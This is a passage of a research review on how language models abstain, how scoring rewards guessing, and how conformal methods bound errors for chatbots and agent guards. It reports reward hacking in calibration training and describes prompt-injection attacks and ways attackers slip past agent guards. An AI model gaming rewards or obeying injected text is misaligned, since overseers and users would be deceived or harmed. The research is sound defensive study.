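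With documents, reasoning made almost no difference to correct abstention on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Correct abstention rose by an average of 11.6 points for six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount for the other seven models. Some models from 2026 also got worse, with the rate falling from 83% to 65% for Gemma 4 31B and from 36% to 16% for Qwen3.5 27B. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

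### Better judgement or just more caution?

A model can abstain on more unanswerable questions by abstaining more often on everything, so Thakur and colleagues also measured the share of answerable questions that each model attempted. They tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

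To judge this trade-off, the researchers drew a frontier through the other models' best results, showing the highest rate of correct abstention at each rate of attempted answers. The three specially trained models were on or near this frontier, but none was beyond it. Gemma 4 31B, which has about ten times as many parameters as Trust-Align 3B and no such training, abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. If 100 of a bank's 1,000 questions were unanswerable, Trust-Align 3B would correctly decline about 6 more of them than Gemma but leave about 470 more answerable questions unanswered.

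However, Trust-Align's abstentions are not random. If its original model had declined extra questions at random until it reached 89.3%, it would have attempted at most 17% of the answerable ones. The trained model can therefore tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones to some extent. The original model may already have had this ability, in which case a threshold on its confidence could have worked just as well. The frontier can't show whether it did, because it compares different models, whereas a risk-coverage curve varies the threshold within one model.

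Giving the models documents improved both sides of the trade-off. Averaged over the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, a single search raised correct abstention from 17% to 56% and attempted answers from 91% to 97%. When models could request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell to 46%, while accuracy rose by less than a point. In one case, a model correctly abstained on a question about a new creature after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about a similar creature.

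### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because the tests developers use to judge them reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 4 more right. The guesser wins 64 to 60, despite making 36 errors. With a penalty of one point per error, it would lose 28 to 60.

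*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four prominent benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for abstaining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proposes an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the question. If an error loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If errors carry no penalty, it should always guess.

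One experiment tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows the results on 4,326 factual questions, first without and then with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
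| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the researchers didn't state the rule, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. One who also penalized errors would accept it, whether or not the model was told about the penalty. Stating the rule lets one test cover several penalties, including zero, without marking a model down for following the wrong one.

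The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination they cause. It also shows that the models needed better estimates of their own accuracy as well as better incentives. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though the instructions stated the rule. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right with the 3-point penalty, or fewer than 90% with the 9-point penalty.

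Some evaluators now penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 report, which uses a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), do Rosario, Younes and Pires tested commercial products that answer questions from documents. They deducted four points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. They didn't state the penalty in their questions because they wanted to measure how often the products abstain in ordinary use, where customers rarely state one.

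Changing the rewards in training can have unintended effects. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some models learned to abstain in order to be wrong on purpose. The experiments counted abstentions as wrong answers, and some of the reward functions gave a high reward for a wrong answer with low confidence. A rise in abstention during training may therefore mean that the model is exploiting the reward.

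Even a model with useful confidence estimates may not act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for errors, but not the confidence threshold it implied, and let them decide whether to answer. The models scored lower than they could have by acting optimally on their own stated confidence. A bank whose chatbot has this problem could ask it for an answer and a confidence estimate every time, and apply the threshold itself.

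## Can the error rate of generated answers be guaranteed?

A threshold that gave a 5% error rate on a bank's graded questions may give a higher one on new questions. Conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate for a classifier by scoring every label and returning a set of labels.

This method doesn't transfer directly to text, because nobody can score every possible reply. Even if someone could, the set would hold a vast number of replies that differ mainly in wording, and a customer couldn't use it. Applying the method to one token at a time doesn't help either, because a guarantee about separate tokens can't be converted into one about the whole answer, as Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) explain in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Researchers have therefore changed what the system returns.

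### Sampling until the set probably contains a good answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build a set by sampling:

1. Sample a reply from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to a reply already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop if the confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after a maximum number of samples (20 in their experiments). Otherwise, return to step 1.

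If each sample independently had a 40% chance of being acceptable, five samples would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one acceptable reply, since 0.6⁵ is about 0.08. In practice this chance is unknown and varies between questions, so the researchers fit the three thresholds (for similarity, quality and set confidence) to calibration questions. Fitting them requires a way to check whether a reply is acceptable.

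For each combination of thresholds, the method counts the calibration questions for which the set contained no acceptable reply. Suppose the bank allows a miss rate of 10% and a combination misses on 12 of 200 questions. A combination with a true miss rate of 10% would miss on 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the bank can be fairly confident that this combination's true rate is below 10%. The method corrects for testing many combinations. Among those that pass, it picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, it returns no set.

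The guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable reply | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new questions and the outer one is over random draws of the calibration data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets would give thresholds that work for at least 90% of new questions. Like the guarantee for a classifier, this one averages over easy and hard questions.

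Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average miss rate stayed within the target on all three. On trivia, the average set was less than half as large when the model's probabilities, rather than a count of samples, determined when to stop sampling.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the check for acceptability. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if labelling software found the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report, so the software's mistakes carry over into the guarantee. The user also has to work out which reply is acceptable. Several draft letters might be useful to an underwriter, who can choose between them, but a customer asking a chatbot a question probably can't tell which of five replies is right.

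### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

Mohri and Hashimoto's method makes an answer vaguer until it is probably correct, then returns that single answer. It treats an answer as the set of all statements that would make it true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents every statement that places his birth somewhere in Kentucky, including the true one, which names a farm in Hodgenville. "Lincoln was born in the United States" represents a larger set. Making an answer vaguer is therefore like adding labels to a classifier's prediction set. An answer's set contains the truth exactly when the answer is correct, so the method doesn't need to list the set's members.

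In practice, the method makes an answer vaguer by deleting claims:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
2. People mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. If the claims score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and only the third is false, the threshold must be just above 0.6. The true claim at 0.4 is lost as well.
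4. Sort these thresholds and pick one by the same rank rule as for a classifier. With 50 answers and a permitted error rate α of 20%, this is the 41st smallest.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and merge the rest into a readable text.

The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the calibration answers and the new question together. It doesn't have the second level that Quach and colleagues provide, so it makes no promise about the calibration set that a particular bank happens to collect. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 graded answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result matched the target, but the results of individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Testing on only 25 answers accounts for part of that spread. Even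 with unlimited test data, theory predicts a standard deviation of about 8 points for 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%, falling to just over 1 point for 1,000.

The researchers applied the method to answers from GPT-4, scoring each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

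A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the answers less useful. If a model repeats the same false claim in every sample, that claim gets a high score. The threshold then has to rise above that score, which also removes many true claims. It can rise so far that no claims are left, and an empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee.

True claims can also mislead when others are deleted. Suppose the bank's chatbot writes that a loan has no arrangement fee but a large early repayment fee. If the method deletes the second claim, the customer gets a true answer that omits the large fee. In mathematics, deleting one step can leave later ones without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates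 the distribution from which the model generates answers instead of filtering finished ones.

### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

The bank could also send each answer whole or not at all. Conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction, provides a way to set the threshold. It works for any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the chatbot sends a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it refuses. The bank takes the loosest threshold for which

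(wrong answers sent on the calibration questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the next answer being wrong. With 500 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss is then at most α, averaged over the calibration data and the new question.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies this approach to free-text questions. The model samples several responses and rates their similarity, and the system refuses to answer when the similarity is below a threshold. The error rate stayed within its bound on several datasets. On a dataset with long responses, the system refused far fewer questions with these similarity scores than with scores based on token probabilities. The method needs a second threshold to decide when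 a response matches the reference answer. The paper sets the two thresholds separately, while *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting both from one calibration set.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. The error rate among the answers it gives can be much higher. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve hard mathematics problems within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. They scored each answer by the probabilities of its least likely tokens, which requires generating only one answer per problem. With a target of 6.5%, risk control cut wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems. But the system answered only 16.6% of all problems correctly, so about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong.

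A customer who receives an answer cares about the error rate among the answers given. Conformal risk control can't limit this rate directly, because a stricter threshold can make it worse. If a system gives ten answers with one error, and a stricter threshold removes five of the right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that when a loss can rise as well as fall, the actual risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that one additional case has little effect on the outcome. Losses that can only fall guarantee this stability.

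Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, limits the error rate among answers with a different procedure. It starts at the strictest threshold, measures the error rate among the calibration answers that pass, and adds a safety margin. It then loosens the threshold step by step until the total exceeds the target. The simplest margin is

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of answers that pass. For δ = 0.1 and 600 answers, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the measured error rate must be 5% or lower to certify a target of 10%. With 100 answers, the margin is 12 points, and not even a perfect record would be enough. The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the chosen threshold keeps the average error rate among new answers within the target.

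### How many questions must the system refuse?

Suppose that a system would have an error rate of μ if it answered everything, and that the bank wants an error rate of at most α among the answers it sends. Let a be the share of questions that the system refuses. Wrong answers that it sends can make up at most α(1 − a) of all questions. Wrong answers that it withholds can make up at most a, which happens if every refused question would have gone wrong. The two together must account for all the errors, so

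μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a,

which gives

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

One of Kotte's models, with 3 billion parameters, had an error rate of 0.42 at finding the names of people, places and organizations in news text. To reduce the error rate to 0.10 among the answers it sends, the system must refuse at least (0.42 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 35.6%, of inputs. For example, if 1,000 answers are each either right or wrong and 420 are wrong, refusing 356 of the wrong ones leaves 644 answers with 64 errors, or about 10%. The weaker guarantee of conformal risk control, which counts errors as a share of all inputs, would still require the system to refuse at least 32%.

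No calibration method can bring the refusal rate below this floor, and most systems will have to refuse more, because reaching it requires a confidence score that never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the error rate among the answers given would be 42% at every threshold, and the system could meet the target only by refusing everything. Systems also have to refuse more when answers can be partly wrong. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the floor is one third, but even a system with a perfect ranking has to refuse half.

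The table shows the floors for two model sizes at a target of 10%.

| Task | Error, 3 billion parameters | Must refuse | Error, 72 billion parameters | Must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| Trivia | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Google search questions | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Humanities exam questions | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

These are older open models. A better model has a lower floor because it makes fewer errors, but improving the calibration method cannot lower the floor.

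Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets from 5% to 20%. The simplest of three statistical tests certified 51 combinations, and the most sensitive certified 80, or 11%. No certified combination exceeded its target on the test data. The most sensitive test certified 72 of the 88 combinations where the loss varied little between answers, but only 8 of the other 628. The only task that Kotte could certify for every model size at a 10% target was extracting data into fixed fields, which the models rarely got wrong.

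A combination that failed certification might still have met its target with more calibration data or a better confidence score. Looser targets helped somewhat. With a 40% target, the best test for each task certified 28% of the combinations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions. A bank could start by estimating the floor from a few hundred graded answers before it calibrates anything.

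### When the questions or the system change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases are exchangeable with the new ones. This assumption can fail even if users keep asking the same questions, because a generator's answers also depend on its settings and on the other text in its input.

Changing only the questions can be enough to break the guarantee. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests, moving from news to social media or Wikipedia, or from trivia to Google searches. The error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 tests, and in the other two the system refused almost everything. Without refusals, the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%. To meet the target, they would have had to refuse at least a third of the inputs, and often far more, but a threshold set on easier data isn't necessarily that strict.

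Changing the model that writes the answers can also break the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested claim deletion on models that receive a reference text with each question. They calibrated it either on answers from the model under test or on the 50 answers per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. When they calibrated on the GPT-4 answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some ways of scoring claims still met the target for one model, but they deleted many more true claims and met the target less reliably for other models.

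In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of fully true answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data as well brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

Empty answers can hide errors because they count as factual. If 60 of 100 answers are empty and 30 of the other 40 are fully true, 90% of the answers count as factual, but a quarter of the non-empty ones contain an error. Chen and colleagues therefore report how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many contain enough to answer the question. A better scorer may not require a bigger model. Small models trained to check whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

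The same model can become less reliable if its operator changes the settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on four tasks with fixed lists of labels. They varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. For one task, a set of difficult exam questions, they kept the deployment settings fixed and varied the calibration settings. When the two matched, 90.2% of the prediction sets contained the right answer, against a target of 90%. When they differed, an average of 63.9% did, and 50.8% in the worst case.

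Changing only the temperature can remove the right answer from a set. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the calibrated rule includes every option above 0.25, so the set contains the first two. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which removes the second option even if it is the right answer. In the audit, the size and direction of the effect varied between models and tasks, so an operator can't apply a standard correction. The audit didn't cover open-ended text, but scores for text also depend on settings such as temperature.

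Other agents can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. When they then showed the models a made-up conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. It didn't fall when the other agents disagreed with one another or were all correct.

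Coverage fell further on some questions than it did on average. In the system Hu and Su built by combining the four models, conformal coverage fell from 87% to 47% on questions where the system gave the right answer only just enough probability to include it in the answer set. An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing the right answers. The researchers targeted the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident and cut coverage on them from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell by only 4 points, to 86%, which a bank that monitors the average might easily overlook. The attack also defeated a rule that lets agents act without human approval when the set contains a single answer, because that answer was sometimes the attacker's.

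### Repairs and the feedback they need

Weighted calibration needs the least feedback, because it uses labelled questions from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new setting. It gives more weight to the old questions that resemble the new ones. If mortgages made up 10% of the bank's calibration questions and make up 30% of its current ones, each mortgage question should count three times and each of the others about 0.78 times. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to text. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, and uses the classifier's output to set the weights. When the subject of multiple-choice questions changed, this kept coverage closer to the target than ordinary calibration did.

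Weighting assumes that only the mix of questions has changed. It can't correct for a new temperature or for misleading agents, because these leave the questions the same and all the weights would be equal. It also works badly when few of the old questions resemble the new ones.

Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest handling a change of settings by calibrating separately for every configuration that might be in use, then adopting the threshold that admits the most labels. The resulting sets are valid under any of those configurations, but larger than necessary for most. The operator has to list every configuration in advance and needs labelled data for each.

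If labels from the new setting are available, the bank can calibrate again. Chen and Li did this to achieve their 5.8% on a benchmark that the model hadn't been trained on. They used a few hundred labelled problems and didn't need to retrain the model.

Online adjustment needs a continuous supply of labels. Suppose the bank wants wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions, and the chatbot answers when its confidence is above a threshold λ. After each question, the bank sets

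new λ = λ + γ(e − 0.1),

where e is 1 if the chatbot sent a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. If γ is 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001. Over T questions, the average error rate exceeds 10% by exactly the total rise in the threshold divided by γT. Confidence can't go above 1, so after 10,000 questions the excess is at most about 1 percentage point, however the questions have changed.

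The guaranteed error rate is a long-run average, so a month with few errors can offset a week with many. Refusals count as correct, so a chatbot that answers half of its questions and gets 20% of those answers wrong has an error rate of only 10%. The bank also has to find out whether each answer it sent was right.

Kotte reports that online adjustment missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, just as the fixed threshold did. But the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the system answer more when it should answer less, so the experiment is poor evidence about online adjustment. The floor still applies, so any version that met the target in those transfers would have had to refuse a large share of the inputs.

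Kotte's alternative is a monitor that keeps an upper bound on the average error rate so far for every possible threshold at once. These bounds remain valid under repeated checking, and the system answers only at thresholds whose bound is below the target. The method met the target in all 16 transfers, and on other data where the target was achievable, it still answered 65–97% of inputs. It requires feedback on whether each answer was correct, including answers the system withheld.

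According to Kotte, labels on sent answers alone can't support such a guarantee if the data can change arbitrarily. In the proof, an adversary ensures that the first answer sent is wrong, which puts the system's error rate at 100%. Labels on withheld answers wouldn't prevent this either, because they also arrive after the system decides whether to send an answer. But they would show how reliable a looser threshold would be without exposing customers to its errors.

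If a bank's chatbot withholds some answers and passes those questions to staff, the bank could collect some of these labels cheaply by comparing each employee's reply with the withheld answer. It would still have to pay someone to check the answers the chatbot sent, since no employee has seen those.

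## Can an agent withhold risky actions as a classifier withholds predictions?

When a classifier abstains, a person takes over the case before any action has been taken. A guard can provide a similar safeguard for an agent. It is a separate program that scores each action the agent proposes and lets it run only if the score is acceptable. *DreamGuard (2026)* describes a guard that passes, holds or blocks each action. Other guards respond to an unacceptable score by stopping the task, prompting the user to confirm, prompting the agent to reconsider or handing the work to a person.

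Withholding an action is harder than withholding a prediction. Once the bank's agent has emailed a decision letter, nobody can take it back. If the guard stops the agent after it has corrected an applicant's income but before it has recalculated the loan, the file will contain the new income and a loan based on the old one, which may be worse than if the agent had never started. Each of the guard's decisions also affects what the agent proposes next. If the guard blocks a credit bureau query, the agent may guess the applicant's debts instead, and its later proposals will then differ from those the bank used to set the threshold.

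### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied an early version of the problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the system keeps every option above a conformal threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

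In a task with several steps, the robot's choices affect what it sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks. A task's score is the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If those probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.2, and only a threshold of 0.2 or lower keeps the right option at every step. A threshold low enough for three quarters of the calibration tasks, plus a small margin, will keep the right option at every step in at least three quarters of new tasks.

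The guarantee holds only if the person chooses carefully. As long as the right option is in the set, a careful person picks it and the robot stays on the correct path, which is the only path the calibration data cover.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked in 92% of them. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the system settled on a correct plan 87% of the time. It completed the task only 76% of the time, because the arm sometimes failed and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures. The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the system needs help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters, the system still met the kitchen target for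 plans but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

### A guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Its guard scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1, using the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history. It has to score the action as well as the screen because "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can appear on the same screen. It also treats the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't redefine the task. In one test, at the same threshold, 1.3% of all proposed actions were harmful and still went ahead when the goal was fixed, compared with 5.6% when it wasn't.

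CORA sets the threshold by conformal risk control, counting harmful actions instead of wrong answers. With 199 calibration actions and a budget α of 5%, at most 9 harmful actions may pass, since (9 + 1) / 200 is exactly 5%. If the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions is 0.62, the threshold must be just below 0.62. Any new action that scores above the threshold goes to a second model, which decides whether to abort the task, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider.

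Feng and colleagues built Phone-Harm to test the guard. It has 150 tasks that could lead to harm and 150 harmless ones. The potentially harmful tasks cover 29 apps and are split equally among harmful requests (such as sharing a document of passwords), malicious on-screen messages and situations where mistakes are easy to make (such as a one-tap purchase). The table compares the phone agent AutoGLM with and without CORA. The first three rows come from the potentially harmful tasks and the last from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of ordinary phone tasks.

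| Measure | AutoGLM alone | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful executed actions, share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harmful executed actions, share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| Steps executed | 44% | 80% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the guard, the agent did slightly more harm per step but slightly less per executed step, because it executed far more steps. The paper calls the share of steps executed the "Goal Achievement Rate", but an agent can execute every step and still fail the task. The agent completed only two more of the 20 tasks with the guard, which could easily be chance. The figures for AutoGLM without the guard are also inconsistent. By the paper's formulas, its harm rate among executed steps should be 3.58 / 44.4, or about 8%.

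CORA's second model intervened on 19% of the steps in potentially harmful tasks and 0.4% of the steps in harmless ones. The low rate on harmless tasks would put little burden on users, but it may not hold elsewhere. On MobileRisk, another safety test for phone agents, CORA detected 76% of the risky cases and raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones.

A budget can also be too loose to have any effect. Without a guard, AutoGLM's harm rate was 3.58% of all steps, so it would already have met a 5% budget on these tasks. Before choosing a budget, a bank should measure how often its agent proposes something harmful.

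The guarantee doesn't formally apply to Phone-Harm, because people wrote those tasks separately from the calibration data. Even on data from the same source, actions within one task depend on each other. Feng and colleagues keep related tasks in the same data split, which prevents leakage but doesn't make the actions exchangeable. In one of their tests with a 5% budget, the calibrated threshold let through harmful actions at a rate of 5.67%. The guarantee concerns an average, so one overshoot doesn't refute it, but a bank can't assume that every batch of work will stay within the budget.

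### Harm per action and harm per task

As with withheld answers, conformal risk control measures harm as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the guard blocks, so the rate among executed actions can be higher. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as ensuring that at most 1% of "autonomous actions" are harmful. But if the guard allows 400 of 1,000 proposed actions and 10 of those 400 are harmful, the budget is met even though 2.5% of executed actions are harmful.

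The rate of harm per task can be much higher than the rate per action. If a task involves 50 proposed actions, a 1% budget per action allows an expected 0.5 harmful executions per task. The share of tasks harmed depends on how the harmful actions cluster. If no task has more than one, half of the tasks are harmed. If they occur independently, 39% are, and if they always come in groups of five, 10% are. To be sure of harming at most 5% of tasks, the bank would need a budget of 0.1% per action. That requires at least 999 calibration actions, even if the threshold blocks every harmful one.

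*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some of the messages it reads contain an attacker's instructions. The researchers replayed 984 logged tasks for each of two 14-billion-parameter models. For one model, a guard calibrated to keep the rate of harmful steps below 5% held it to 2.7%, but 13.3% of tasks still involved harm, the same share as with no guard. The researchers designed this guard themselves as a comparison, and it divides by executed actions, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't test CORA.

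Their alternative calibrates on tasks. For each possible threshold, they replay every logged task up to the first action the guard would stop and check whether any harm has occurred by then. They then apply CORA's rule, counting tasks with harm instead of harmful actions. This requires the tasks to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them.

With a 5% budget, harm occurred in 3.5% of tasks for one model and 4.1% for the other, but the guard interrupted about half of the first model's tasks and 99% of the second's. The share of tasks the first model completed on its own fell from 44% without the guard to roughly 17% with it.

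A guard has to stop this much work when it can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose an agent emails documents outside the bank, and 20% of these emails leak private data. If the guard checks only the proposed email, and the leaks look like the rest, it can keep leaks to 5% of tasks only by blocking three quarters of all the emails, including three quarters of the harmless ones. In general, if a share p of these indistinguishable actions is harmful and the limit on harm is α, the guard must stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones.

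G-CARB therefore gives the scorer the earlier steps linked to the proposed action, such as the step where the agent read the private document. In artificial tasks built around such links, it stopped every leak without stopping any harmless tasks, while a scorer given only the current action stopped two thirds of the harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, however, randomly selecting the same number of earlier steps worked about as well.

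Calibrating on whole tasks isn't enough if the calculation ignores harm done before the guard steps in. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also treats a complete run as one case, but it counts the loss as zero whenever the system intervenes. If an agent emails a private document at step 3 and the guard stops it at step 6, Yu and colleagues count the task as harmful, while Opoku and Banahene don't. Opoku and Banahene's approach suits work that stays in draft until the guard has scored the whole file, such as a decision letter.

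### Rates for different parts of an action

An average can also hide harm within a single action, because an action has several fields, such as a payment's amount and destination account. Text from an incoming email may legitimately influence the body of a reply, but it should never determine where a payment goes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sorts the fields of a tool call by role, such as "target" for a recipient or an account. It counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the guard allows it.

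If target fields make up a share p of all fields and the average violation rate is α, the rate among target fields can be as high as α / p. In the study's data, p was about 12%, so the rate in target fields could be about 8% even with an average of 1%. Something close to this worst case happened on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through untrusted text. With a budget of 10%, the average violation rate was only 2.9%, but the guard let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

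The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role, using only fields with that role. The table shows results for six models on replayed tasks. The guard can either reject a flagged call or replace the suspicious value with a trusted one, such as the account the user originally gave.

| Guard | Attacks that changed a high-risk field | Tasks completed, rejecting calls | Tasks completed, replacing values |
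|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Separate thresholds stopped every attack but also prevented much of the useful work. Their results differed from the single threshold's partly because the budgets were different: 1% or 2% for the high-risk roles, compared with 10% for the single threshold. Replacing values preserved more of the work than rejecting calls, but it requires a trusted fallback value.

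Rare roles are hard to certify. A 1% budget needs at least 99 calibration fields, but passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers only the pool's average, not credentials on their own.

The scorer is another weak point. It compares each value with the untrusted text and the user's request, so it relies heavily on attackers' text being copied word for word. Without the copied text, a similar scorer's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than guessing. Recalibration kept violations within the budget, but only by blocking or changing 84% of the harmless fields. The method also doesn't check whether the agent chose the right tool or left out a necessary action.

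### Guarantees for a model that keeps changing

A threshold fitted to one version of an agent may be wrong after an update. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital that retrains its own model every week and wants at most 5% of the answers it releases to fail a rule-based check at all times, not just on average over a year.

Their method keeps a running score for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Every score starts at 1. Whenever an output would have passed a threshold, the method updates that threshold's score E:

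new E = E × (1 − λ(e − α)),

where e is 1 if the output fails the check and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the size of the change. With a budget α of 5% and λ fixed at 0.5, a good output multiplies the score by 1.025 and a bad one by 0.525. If the true failure rate is 5%, these cancel out on average, and if it is higher, the score tends to shrink. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 600 chance of ever reaching 600. So if the method requires a score of 600 before it uses a threshold, the chance of ever approving an unsafe one is at most 15 in 600, or 2.5%. In this example, approval takes at least 260 good outputs. The method then uses the loosest approved threshold.

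The calculation allows the model to change between outputs, but only if an approved threshold stays safe. If an update makes the model worse, an earlier approval may no longer be justified. Khosravi and Huo offer a version that discards all approvals at fixed intervals. After each reset, the system needs roughly 100 to 400 outputs to approve a threshold again.

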